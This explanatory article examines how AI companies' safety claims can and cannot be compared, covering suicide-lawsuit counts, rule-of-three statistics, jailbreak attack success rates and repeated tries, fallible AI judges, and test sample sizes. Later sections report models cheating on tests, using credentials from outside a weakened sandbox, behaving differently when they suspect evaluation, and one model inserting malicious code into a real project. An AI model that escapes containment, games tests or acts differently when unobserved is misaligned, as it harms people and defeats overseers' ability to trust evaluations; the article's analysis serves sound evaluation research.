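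Safety advertising can be informative and legitimate. Volvo has sold cars on safety for decades, and independent crash tests let buyers compare its cars with others. Airlines share a minimum safety standard that passengers trust, and carmakers also have a common test. AI developers have no comparable standard or test, so each is free to describe its own safety, and a careful developer has good reason to do so.

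Warnings about danger also affect airlines and AI companies differently. Calling an aeroplane dangerous would drive passengers away, but calling an AI model dangerous also suggests that it is powerful, which may attract customers.

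## What does a count of deaths or accidents show about which product is safer?

In a deposition (sworn pretrial testimony) for his lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk made the kind of comparison that airlines avoid, saying that "nobody has committed suicide because of Grok" but that "apparently they have because of ChatGPT". The testimony became public in February 2026, and The Hans India's *Musk Accuses OpenAI of Safety Lapses, Says Grok Has ‘Cleaner Track Record’* dates the recording to the previous September. Bizz Buzz's *Musk attacks OpenAI’s safety record in deposition, defends xAI’s Grok* (2026) reports that the remark came up during questions about an open letter Musk had signed in March 2023, which called for a pause in developing AI systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4.

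Musk's statement is one of the rare outcome claims, but it compares two counts, and one of them is zero.

### The deaths and the images

When Musk testified, the best-known case was that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose family had sued OpenAI a few weeks earlier. According to Fortune (2025), the complaint alleges that Raine first used ChatGPT for homework and later told it about his suicidal thoughts. It also alleges that the chatbot gave him information about methods and only sometimes pointed him to crisis services. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. In a filing quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that Raine had shown risk factors for self-harm for several years before he used ChatGPT.

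More families sued that autumn. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) combined twelve suits into one proceeding on 3 February, a few weeks before Musk's testimony came out. In a petition covering the first eight suits, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing and designed it to make users dependent by storing intimate details, behaving like a human and agreeing with whatever they felt. Five of those eight suits concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the proceeding had grown to 33 suits by December 2026.

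The main allegations against Grok instead concern non-consensual nude images. In January 2026, such images generated by Grok flooded X, and some allegedly showed minors. California's attorney general and European regulators opened investigations. Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) reports that in November two state attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies over the images. A British lawmaker has also sued over fake images of herself, and Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) reports that Musk's AI company denies liability.

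A count of suicides leaves all of this out. A count of people who found fake sexual images of themselves online would probably make Grok look much worse than ChatGPT. Arithmetic can't settle how many such images are as bad as one death, so a company that chooses the measure can often choose which product looks safer. Many of the people in the images may never have used Grok, so dividing their number by the number of Grok users would not give a meaningful rate.

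### When zero means very little

Suicide is still a serious enough harm to compare on its own, but a small product can easily have no recorded suicides by luck. Suppose product A has 1 billion users, product B has 20 million, and each causes one death per 50 million users a year.

| Hypothetical | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 million | 20 million |
| True rate (deaths per million users a year) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
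| Expected deaths in a year | 20 | 0.4 |
| Chance of a year with no deaths | About 2 in a billion | 67% |

If deaths happen independently of one another, the chance of seeing none in a year is e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number. For B that is e^(−0.4), or about 0.67. In about two years out of three, B would cause no deaths and its owner could truthfully say so, while A would cause about 20, even though the two are equally dangerous.

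The rule of three estimates how high a product's death rate could be when no deaths have been recorded. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). If the expected number of deaths were 3, the chance of seeing none would be e^(−3), or about 5%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, an expected number above 3 is implausible, but any lower number remains possible. Dividing 3 by the exposure gives the highest death rate consistent with the record.

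For B, the upper limit is 3 divided by 20 million users, or 0.15 deaths per million, which is 7.5 times A's true rate. B's year without a death is therefore consistent with a product that is perfectly safe, as dangerous as A, or seven times as dangerous. To show that it is no more dangerous than A, B would need 150 million user-years without a death, which would take seven and a half years at its present size. A's count is much more informative, because 20 deaths among 1,000 million users put its rate between roughly 0.012 and 0.031 per million.

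### ChatGPT's and Grok's users

The real gap in size is smaller than in the example. According to Social Media Today, SpaceX reported in the filing for its share sale that Grok had about 117 million monthly users as of March 2026. OpenAI said in February that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, and the figure had passed 1.2 billion by December (DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*). Weekly users are also monthly users, so ChatGPT had at least 7.7 times as many monthly users as Grok early in the year.

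In January 2026, Musk shared a post that blamed ChatGPT for nine deaths since its release in 2022, five of them suicides, and told people not to let their loved ones use it, NDTV reports. If the post was right about the five suicides and Grok was exactly as dangerous per user, Grok would be expected to have caused about 0.65 suicides, with a 52% chance of having caused none. By the rule of three, a count of zero for Grok is consistent with any suicide rate per user up to about 4.6 times ChatGPT's. Even these figures overstate the evidence that Grok is safer, because they treat the two products as equally old, although Grok came out a year later.

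A longer list of deaths would make chance a weaker explanation for Grok's count of zero. If the 33 suits now before the San Francisco court involved deaths at the same rate as the first group, five in eight, there would be about 20 deaths. At the same ratio of users, we would expect 2.6 deaths from an equally dangerous Grok, and the chance of none would be about 7%. If Grok's count were still zero, Musk's comparison would start to look like real evidence, provided both counts were complete and measured the same thing.

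The number of users is also a crude measure of exposure. Somebody who asks Grok to explain a post on X takes much less risk than somebody who confides in a chatbot for hours every night. Fortune (2026) calculates that 1.6% of Grok's users pay for it, against roughly 5% for ChatGPT in 2025, so the average Grok user may rely on it less. Hours of conversation would be a better denominator, and the number of conversations with people in distress would be better still.

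### Did the chatbot cause the death?

The World Health Organization estimates that roughly 9 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 80,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million users and 10,000 of Grok's 117 million would die by suicide in a year even if neither chatbot had any effect. Chatbot users are not a random sample, but these numbers would have to be wildly wrong for it to be plausible that no Grok user had died by suicide. Musk's claim about deaths "because of" a chatbot therefore depends entirely on whether the chatbot caused them.

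Lawsuits are a poor way to measure that effect. If ChatGPT raised or lowered its users' risk of suicide by 1%, it would cause or prevent about 800 deaths a year. A few dozen suits could be filed in either case, because nobody sues over a death that a chatbot prevented, and most families of people it slightly harmed would have no reason to suspect the chatbot.

Individual cases are also hard to resolve. Raine's family and OpenAI may both be right about what the chat history contains, since a chatbot can urge someone to get help a hundred times and still do harm in other messages. The plaintiffs' lawyers have picked a case without the usual alternative explanation. Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the groups behind the suits, says that Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old whose father sued in October, had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional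 cause for his death. If so, OpenAI could not use its defence from the Raine case, but that still would not prove that the conversations caused his death. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article, predicts that such negligence and wrongful-death claims will turn on causation and the facts of each case. Many may also settle without a court deciding the question.

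### Who uses it, and who finds out

Two chatbots can have different death rates because different people use them. Suppose one in a hundred users of the first is in a crisis, but only one in a thousand users of the second. Even if each crisis were a fifth as likely to end in death with the first chatbot, it would still have twice as many deaths per user. Sam Altman made a similar point in reply to Musk's January post, saying that "almost a billion people" use ChatGPT and that some of them "may be in very fragile mental states". This is a fair reason not to treat the count as a measure of quality, but it is a weaker defence against the lawsuits, because a company that knows fragile people use its product can be expected to design for them.

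Someone also has to connect a death to a chatbot before it can be counted. Chatbot conversations are private, so a relative usually has to find them, read them and suspect a connection. People can immediately see the images that Grok posts on X, so problems with those images are easier to discover than similar problems in a private app. Any harm from Grok's private conversations would be as hard to discover as harm from ChatGPT's.

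Publicity then makes some harms much more likely to be counted than others. Once the Raine case was in the news, a family who found ChatGPT conversations on a dead relative's phone knew that other families had sued and which lawyers to call, while a family who found Grok conversations had no such example. The same thing had happened to another chatbot company, Character.AI. The Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law brought the first wrongful-death suit against it in October 2024, and within about a year they represented five more families suing it. They then helped bring the early suits against OpenAI. The number of suits therefore partly reflects which company people have already heard accusations about, though this doesn't make the suits less truthful.

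Accusations can become entries in the incident databases that researchers use. The OECD's incident monitor filed Musk's testimony as a separate AI incident. The AI-written explanation in the entry, OECD's *Elon Musk Accuses OpenAI's ChatGPT of Causing User Harm Amid Legal Disputes* (2026), treats the pending lawsuits and investigations as confirmation that harm occurred. A count of entries by company would add one to OpenAI's total because a competitor had criticised it, although this entry also mentions Grok's images.

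### What happened when OpenAI published its figures

In October 2025 OpenAI published figures close to the better denominator. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Dataconomy (2025) applied the first figure to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users and calculated a total of more than a million people a week. heise online's *ChatGPT* opened with a larger figure, "Millions of people worldwide".

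These figures describe the people who use ChatGPT, not its effect on them. The percentage would be far higher among callers to a crisis hotline. At the same 0.15% rate, today's 1.2 billion users would include 1.8 million such people, so the count would have grown by half even if the product were no more dangerous.

The estimate is also uncertain. OpenAI explained that its detection system has to allow some false alarms to catch enough real cases, and that the false alarms can outnumber the real cases when those are rare. It compared this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, a test that is right 99% of the time would find 99 of the 100 who are ill, but would also flag about 10,000 who are healthy. A company with a more sensitive detector would report more distress than a competitor, even if their users were equally distressed.

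OpenAI also reported that its automated tests rated an updated GPT-5 as 91% compliant with the behaviour the company wanted in more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to make the model fail, and it warned that the error rates did not represent ordinary use. It would therefore be wrong to multiply the remaining 9% by 1.2 million users and conclude that ChatGPT fails 108,000 suicidal people every week.

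OpenAI said that bad responses in real conversations about suicide and self-harm had fallen by an estimated 65%, but it didn't say what share of responses were bad before or after. A fall from 20% to 7% and a fall from 1% to 0.35% are both reductions of 65%, but the first product would still give bad responses 20 times as often as the second.

OpenAI still took a risk by publishing its percentage, which a less open company would have avoided. A developer that never looks for suicidal conversations has no percentage to publish, so reporters can't use one to estimate how many users are affected. As long as disclosure is voluntary and readers compare whatever numbers are available, a company that investigates its own product will tend to look more dangerous than one that doesn't.

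### Cars have miles

Altman's reply to Musk in January included a count of his own. Newswav's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman clash over ChatGPT murder-suicide* quotes him as saying that "apparently more than 50 people have died from crashes related to Autopilot", the driver-assistance system made by Musk's company Tesla. Altman had just pointed out how many people use ChatGPT, but he didn't mention how many miles had been driven with Autopilot.

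Tesla has based its own safety claims on those miles. Its report for the first quarter of 2024 gave one crash for every 7.63 million miles driven with Autopilot on, compared with a US average of about one for every 670,000 miles. Tesla counted a crash against Autopilot if the system had been on at any point in the five seconds before impact, a sensible rule because it includes crashes in which Autopilot switched off just before impact.

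Autopilot looks more than eleven times safer on these figures, but the two crash rates count different kinds of crashes and come from different driving conditions. Tesla counted only crashes violent enough to set off an airbag or a similar restraint, while the national average came from police reports, which include many milder ones. Drivers mostly used Autopilot on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. Teslas are also newer than the average American car, and a human driver was supposed to be watching the road and ready to take over. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, compared Autopilot with Teslas that people drove themselves. Autopilot's crash rate was 43% lower before adjusting for how much of the driving took place on motorways, but only 10% lower afterward. Goodall also estimated that adjusting for drivers' ages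 would raise the reported crash rates by 11%, which matters for any comparison with the general public.

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis, and its comparison with human drivers is much better. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) uses human crash rates from the same cities and kinds of road, adjusted for crashes that people never report to the police. Over those miles, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. The study counted every crash involving a Waymo car, whoever was to blame, so nobody had to decide what caused each one.

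Critics can point out that the researchers worked for Waymo, that estimates of unreported crashes are uncertain and make human drivers look worse, and that the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024) partly answer these objections with an analysis of insurance claims, conducted with the insurer Swiss Re. They found about 90% fewer injury claims against Waymo than against human drivers of recent cars with modern safety features. Waymo took part in this study too, but an insurer has a financial stake in getting such numbers right.

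Waymo's case is strong because it rests on injuries, which are common enough to compare, but even Waymo's mileage was too small for a firm comparison of deaths. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the research organisation RAND, calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe as American drivers, whose rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This is the rule of three again, since 3 divided by that rate is 275 million. Over Waymo's 56.7 million miles, average drivers would be expected to have about 0.6 deaths, almost the same as the 0.65 suicides in the Grok calculation.

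A chatbot developer could copy Waymo's method by comparing all suicides among its users with those among similar people who don't use its chatbot. That would require linking chat accounts to death records, which few users would welcome. Lonely or desperate people may also be more likely to turn to a chatbot, which could skew the comparison. Counting a more common failure would be easier. The closest equivalent to Waymo's injury figures is the share of real conversations about suicide in which a chatbot responds badly. OpenAI published that figure only as a percentage improvement.

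## When can safety test scores from different companies be compared?

A safety test avoids several problems that make a count of deaths unreliable. The tester knows how many requests the model received, sees every answer and can send the same requests to other models. But in January 2026, a team at Microsoft argued that the attack success rate, the usual score in such tests, often can't support the comparisons people draw from it.

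### What an attack success rate estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) begins with a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the old one. These rates describe only the people in the trial, so doctors use them to estimate survival among future patients in a wider population. To call the new treatment better, they must also decide that three-year survival is the right measure, even though side effects and cost matter too. If the researchers had followed one group for two years and the other for three, the survival rates would not be comparable, however many patients were in the trial.

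An attack success rate is an estimate of the probability that a certain kind of attack succeeds, which nobody observes directly. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, that probability depends on what counts as a harmful answer, the set of harmful requests the tester draws from, and the conditions of the test, such as the model's settings and the number of tries. If a tester changes any of these, the probability changes, even for the same model.

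A comparison of two rates is sound if it meets two conditions. The underlying probabilities must be worth comparing as evidence for the claim, which the researchers call conceptual coherence. Each published rate must also be a good estimate of its own probability, which they call measurement validity. Precision alone is not enough, because a tester could count every answer containing the word "hibiscus" as a failure and measure that rate perfectly without learning anything about safety.

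Most jailbreak studies treat refusal as safety, a reasonable but debatable definition, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 shows the trade-off. Among the models Anthropic evaluated as coding and computer-use agents, Opus 5.5 was the most willing to help with harmless and dual-use security tasks, but it also refused malicious requests least often. It would rank last on refusals alone, yet a security team looking for flaws in its own software might still prefer it.

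### One try or fifty

Testers often give an attacker several tries at each request and count the model as having failed if any try works. Chouldechova and colleagues found an earlier academic study that reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two ways of attacking Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The higher score came from generating 392 responses to each request and keeping the most promising one, while the lower score came from a single response per request. A request with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the gap could have come entirely from the number of tries.

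The Microsoft team then tested the effect of repetition alone. They put 160 supposedly harmful requests to a small version of Llama 2, 50 times each, without any trick to get round its training. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a successful attack. An earlier study of the same requests had reported 31% for a single try and 88% for the best of 17 specialised attack methods. The two teams used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, as Chouldechova and colleagues admit. Still, much of the apparent success of clever attacks may come from repeated tries.

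Differences in the number of attempts counted can reverse a comparison between companies. If each attempt to break a system has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. A developer that reports this figure looks far worse than a rival that reports 5% per attempt, even though the rival's system is easier to break.

The average for a single try doesn't contain enough information to convert every score to the same number of tries.

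| Hypothetical system | Success on a single try | At least one success in 50 tries |
|---|---|---|
| A: every request has a 2% chance | 2% | 64% |
| B: every request has a 5% chance | 5% | 92% |
| C: 5% of requests always succeed, the rest never do | 5% | 5% |

B and C have the same single-try score, but an attacker who keeps trying can get B to answer almost every request and C to answer very few. Llama 2 showed a milder version of this difference in another of the team's experiments, with 100 requests. Its single-try rate stayed near 20% under most settings, but its rate over 49 tries rose with settings that made its answers more varied. More requests then had at least a small chance of success on each try, and that chance grew large over many tries.

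A and C can't be ranked without specifying the attacker, because A is safer against someone who asks once and C is safer against someone who keeps asking. For a chatbot that teenagers use, the single-try rate may matter more. For help with weapons or hacking, the many-tries rate probably matters more, unless the developer detects repeated attempts and closes the account.

### Harmful requests and fallible judges

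Even when two testers allow the same number of tries, their requests may not test what they are meant to. The 160 requests in the Llama 2 experiment were supposed to break AI companies' rules, but one of them asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two requests that were clearly allowed. The study that introduced these requests had reported a success rate of over 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but with so few clear violations, that rate is weak evidence of how safe either model was.

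The tester also needs a judge to decide which answers are harmful, usually another AI model. If α is the true success probability, the judge will on average report

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Suppose two systems both give harmful answers half the time. On the first system's answers the judge catches 76% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 16% of the others, and on the second system's answers the figures are 90% and 30%. The judge is right 80% of the time for both, yet it reports success rates of 46% and 60% for two equally dangerous systems.

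Judges do make more errors on some models' answers than on others'. An earlier study found that two different judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe answer for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. AI judges may also favour their own outputs, which is a particular worry when a developer uses its own model to mark a competitor's answers.

When failures are rare, false alarms can outnumber them, as they can in OpenAI's counts of suicidal conversations. Suppose one model fails 0.1% of the time and another 0.5%. A judge that catches every failure but also flags 1% of harmless answers will report rates of about 1.1% and 1.5%. The second model fails five times as often, but its reported rate is only about a third higher. Improving the judge would help far more than adding more test requests.

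People find harm hard to judge too. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with a scoring method. One, who worked on mental health, said that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what was harmful. The paper also cites a review of 210 safety benchmarks, 94% of which disclosed uncertainty about how to label their items.

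The interviewees thought one purpose of a published benchmark was to compare companies. But those who worked in industry said they relied on internal red teaming, user logs and feedback for real decisions. One suspected that companies publicise safety benchmarks "as a part of PR campaign". Five people recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts can't represent the industry, but if their experience is typical, developers don't trust the scores that outsiders can compare.

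The Microsoft team's examples mostly come from academic papers that tested attack methods on models now several years old. The examples show arithmetically how a comparison can go wrong, but they don't show how often claims in today's system cards go wrong in the same way.

### How many tests are enough

Two companies' scores could differ by luck even if they used the same requests, number of tries and judge. In November 2026, Anthropic tested how often its models used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the rates as 3.1% of scenarios for Mythos 5.2, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5.

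Statisticians usually ask for a test large enough to meet two standards. It should find a difference between two equally safe models no more than 5% of the time, and it should detect a real difference at least 80% of the time, which they call 80% power. The number of scenarios needed for each model is then roughly

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. For 3.1% and 3.3%, n is about 121,600. Running the identical scenarios on both models can reduce the number, because chance differences in difficulty then cancel out, but it would still take nearly 4,000 even if the two models failed on almost exactly the same scenarios. Nobody should choose Mythos 5.2 over Opus 5.5 on this result. The gap of 0.2 percentage points would hardly matter even if it were real.

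About 20 scenarios per model would be enough to tell 3.3% from 39%. The improvement since Mythos 5 is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, although other things can also mislead a tester.

The same calculation applies to xAI's claim about honest reporting by coding agents, in which Grok 4.5 scored 84%, GPT-5.5 65% and Claude Opus 4.8 59%. About 80 tasks per model could establish Grok's lead over GPT-5.5, but establishing GPT-5.5's lead over Claude would take about 1,000. A single table can therefore contain both a reliable lead and a doubtful one, and readers can't tell which is which without knowing the number of tasks.

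### Failures too rare to find

Some failures, such as real help with a biological weapon, matter even if they happen once in a hundred thousand requests. A model that fails this rarely may pass every test, and its developer will want to know how much passing proves. Kaur (2026) answered this in July by extending the rule of three in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

Kaur compares two hypotheses about a model. Under the worse one it fails at a rate p, and under the better one at a lower rate rp, where r might be one half. After n independent tests without a failure, the odds in favour of the worse hypothesis are multiplied by

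Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n.

If Λ is close to 1, the tester learns almost nothing from the clean result. Suppose the tester uses 520 requests, the number in the widely used benchmark AdvBench, and starts out thinking the two hypotheses equally likely. If the hypotheses are failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean result cuts the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, that probability falls only to about 44%.

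The formula implies that a tester needs roughly −ln τ / [p(1 − r)] clean results to multiply the odds by a chosen factor τ, so a failure that is ten times rarer requires ten times as many tests.

| Failure rate under the worse hypothesis | Clean tests needed to halve the odds | Clean tests needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 |
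| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 |

If a developer can run only 100,000 independent tests, finding no failures cannot halve the odds of the worse failure rate once that rate is below about one in 72,000. Kaur concludes that developers would need another kind of evidence for a danger that rare, but doesn't say that any particular danger is, because nobody has good figures.

By this formula, clean results are also stronger evidence of safety than many critics think. With 520 requests, a single failure is stronger evidence than no failures only if the worse model's failure rate is below about 0.13%. If the possible failure rates are 1% and 0.5%, one failure in 520 is evidence for the lower rate, because a model with the higher rate would be expected to fail about five times. A company that reports one failure may therefore have given good evidence that its model is fairly safe.

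The eight evaluation suites in Kaur's audit contained between 250 and 2,100 items each. Their chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% ranged from 15% to 59%. Meeting the usual standard for statistical power would take 4,670 tests per model. Kaur acknowledges that the suites don't all measure the same thing, since one tests for excessive refusals and another is a multiple-choice quiz. Kaur also assumes failure rates rather than measuring them. Neither limitation changes the conclusion that the suites can't reliably detect such an improvement, because that follows mainly from their size.

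Many test sets contain less evidence than their size suggests because they include groups of similar requests written from a common template. If the requests come in families of ten and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, a set of 520 requests provides about as much evidence as 274 independent ones. Companies rarely publish enough detail to correct for this. In nine reports from leading developers, Kaur found only one result with both an exact number of failures and an exact number of tests. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 gave four failures among 328 requests, but the company had sampled five answers to each request and didn't say how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. Users receive individual answers, so the report omits the rate that applies to them.

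A skilled attacker can extract much more information than a fixed list of questions. In an example with percentages Kaur invented for illustration, a red-team campaign would break 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of acceptable ones. A single failed campaign would then cut the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. A fixed list would need about 4,400 clean answers to do the same at a failure rate of 0.1%. But if the campaign would break 85% of acceptable models, five failed campaigns would be weaker evidence of safety than the single failure in the first case. So a high attack success rate doesn't by itself make a red team good at telling safe models from unsafe ones. Measuring the real percentages would require reference models already known to be safe or unsafe.

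Clean results from two companies are as easy to misread as Grok's count of zero suicides. Zero failures in 520 tests are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 0.57%, and zero in 2,100 with a rate of up to 0.14%. The second company's upper limit is lower only because it ran more tests.

### Safer, or just more capable?

A large and valid difference in scores may still reflect something other than safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues investigated this in *Safetywashing* (2024) for the Center for AI Safety, which later published the MisAnthropic Statement. They gave each of 26 chat models a general ability score based on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then calculated how closely the models' rankings on various safety benchmarks matched their ranking by ability.

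In each row, a higher benchmark score means a safer model. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The ability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other. Several safety benchmarks had a higher correlation than that with general ability.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
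| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer, used as a test of alignment | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 |
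| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

A company that trained a larger model could therefore report a better score on TruthfulQA and present it as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. Greater ability doesn't improve everything, though, since the more capable models in their sample were more likely to flatter the user. The choice of formula can also matter. The Brier score, which measures whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while another measure of the same property had a correlation of only 0.20.

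A safety benchmark that correlates highly with general capability can still be useful to a customer. A model that avoids medical misconceptions because it knows more medicine is less likely to mislead a patient. Ren and colleagues wanted to identify research that improves safety beyond what ordinary progress would bring, whereas a buyer just wants less harm. When companies are compared, however, their finding means that the one with the most capable model will often score highest on several safety benchmarks without having taken any special care.

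The models in that study included Llama 2 and others of its generation, so the exact correlations are out of date. More recently, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automated monitor to look for models that tried to cheat in its tests. Across developers, attempts to cheat did not rise with capability. The institute treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts, but the results suggest that differences between companies in how often their models try to cheat can have causes other than capability.

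### When a model suspects a test

All of these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as it does in use. That assumption may not hold if the model recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Apollo Research (2026), a company that evaluates models for deception, warned in May that a model capable of both deception and evaluation awareness could look harmless in tests and act differently after release.

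On 2 December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that let people oversee AI systems were weakening. In a pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily believe that it is, or change what it does. Anthropic's own audits came closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. Investigators examined the model's internal states as well as its words, and an AI judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that this happened in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against 36% for Opus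 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The 96% and 43% figures come from different tests with different criteria, so they don't contradict each other.

Evaluation awareness distorts comparisons more when it affects some models more than others. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) found that models can differ in how readily they suggest, unprompted, that they might be in a test. Suppose two models misbehave in 1% of the tasks they recognise as tests and 10% of all others. If one recognises 90% of tests and the other 20%, their measured misbehaviour rates will be 1.9% and 8.2%. A buyer would conclude that the first is about four times as safe, even though both misbehave equally often in real tasks.

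The bias can also go the other way, because a model that thinks nothing in a test is real may be more willing to cause damage. In July 2026, during one of AISI's tests of hacking skill, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project unconnected to the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

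Newer Claude models behaved better in the replays. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this came from improved training or from the models recognising the evaluation. The same doubt applies to the fall from 39% to about 3% in Anthropic's sandbox test. Testing more scenarios can't resolve this doubt, because a model that recognises one artificial scenario can recognise thousands. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

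### Comparisons that hold up

A comparison is strongest when one tester gives each model the same requests and the same number of tries, uses a judge whose errors the tester has measured separately for each model, and finds a difference in scores too large to be luck. Developers can most easily meet these conditions when testing their own successive models, so Anthropic's and OpenAI's claims to have improved on their own earlier models are generally better supported than any claim to have beaten each other's. A tester can meet the same standard across companies by putting rival models through the same test.

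xAI's claim that Grok reports its work more honestly than GPT-5.5 has part of this structure, since it compares models on one test, but the test is private and xAI had a stake in the result. Claims that combine two companies' separately published figures, such as the jailbreak scores for Grok and Astra, are in a much worse position.

Unequal tests can still support a conclusion when the model with the better score took the harder test. If a model fails at least once in 50 tries on only 3% of requests, its single-try failure rate across the same set of requests can't be above 3%. It therefore did better than a rival that fails 5% of the time on a single try, provided the requests and the criterion for harm are the same. Chouldechova and colleagues are right that the two rates measure different things, but here the difference strengthens the conclusion.

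Most of the objections also don't apply to a reproducible failure. However many tests were run, it proves that a model can do something its developer said it would not. Järviniemi and colleagues argue that it remains important evidence even if the model suspected it was in a simulation. But on its own it can't show that a rival's model is safer, because that model may have the same fault and people may not have looked as hard for it.

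## What happens when one tester runs the same tests on rival models?

A single tester can keep the requests, the number of tries and the judge the same for every model, but still has to decide what to test and how to set the models up. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and the results depended heavily on those decisions.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

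OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models: o3 and o4-mini, which reason before they answer, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which don't. Anthropic ran its own tests on the same OpenAI models. The companies tested each other's models through an API, the connection that software developers use, and relaxed some of the usual safeguards. The tests therefore examined something closer to the bare models than to the ChatGPT and Claude apps.

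OpenAI published its half itself. For Anthropic's half, the results below come from a summary, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

| Measure | Tester | Did better | Did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeying the operator's instructions when a user pushes against them | OpenAI | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini |
| Resisting jailbreaks | OpenAI | o3, o4-mini | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 |
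| Giving few wrong answers without web access | OpenAI | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | o3, o4-mini |
| Giving many right answers without web access | OpenAI | o3 | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 |
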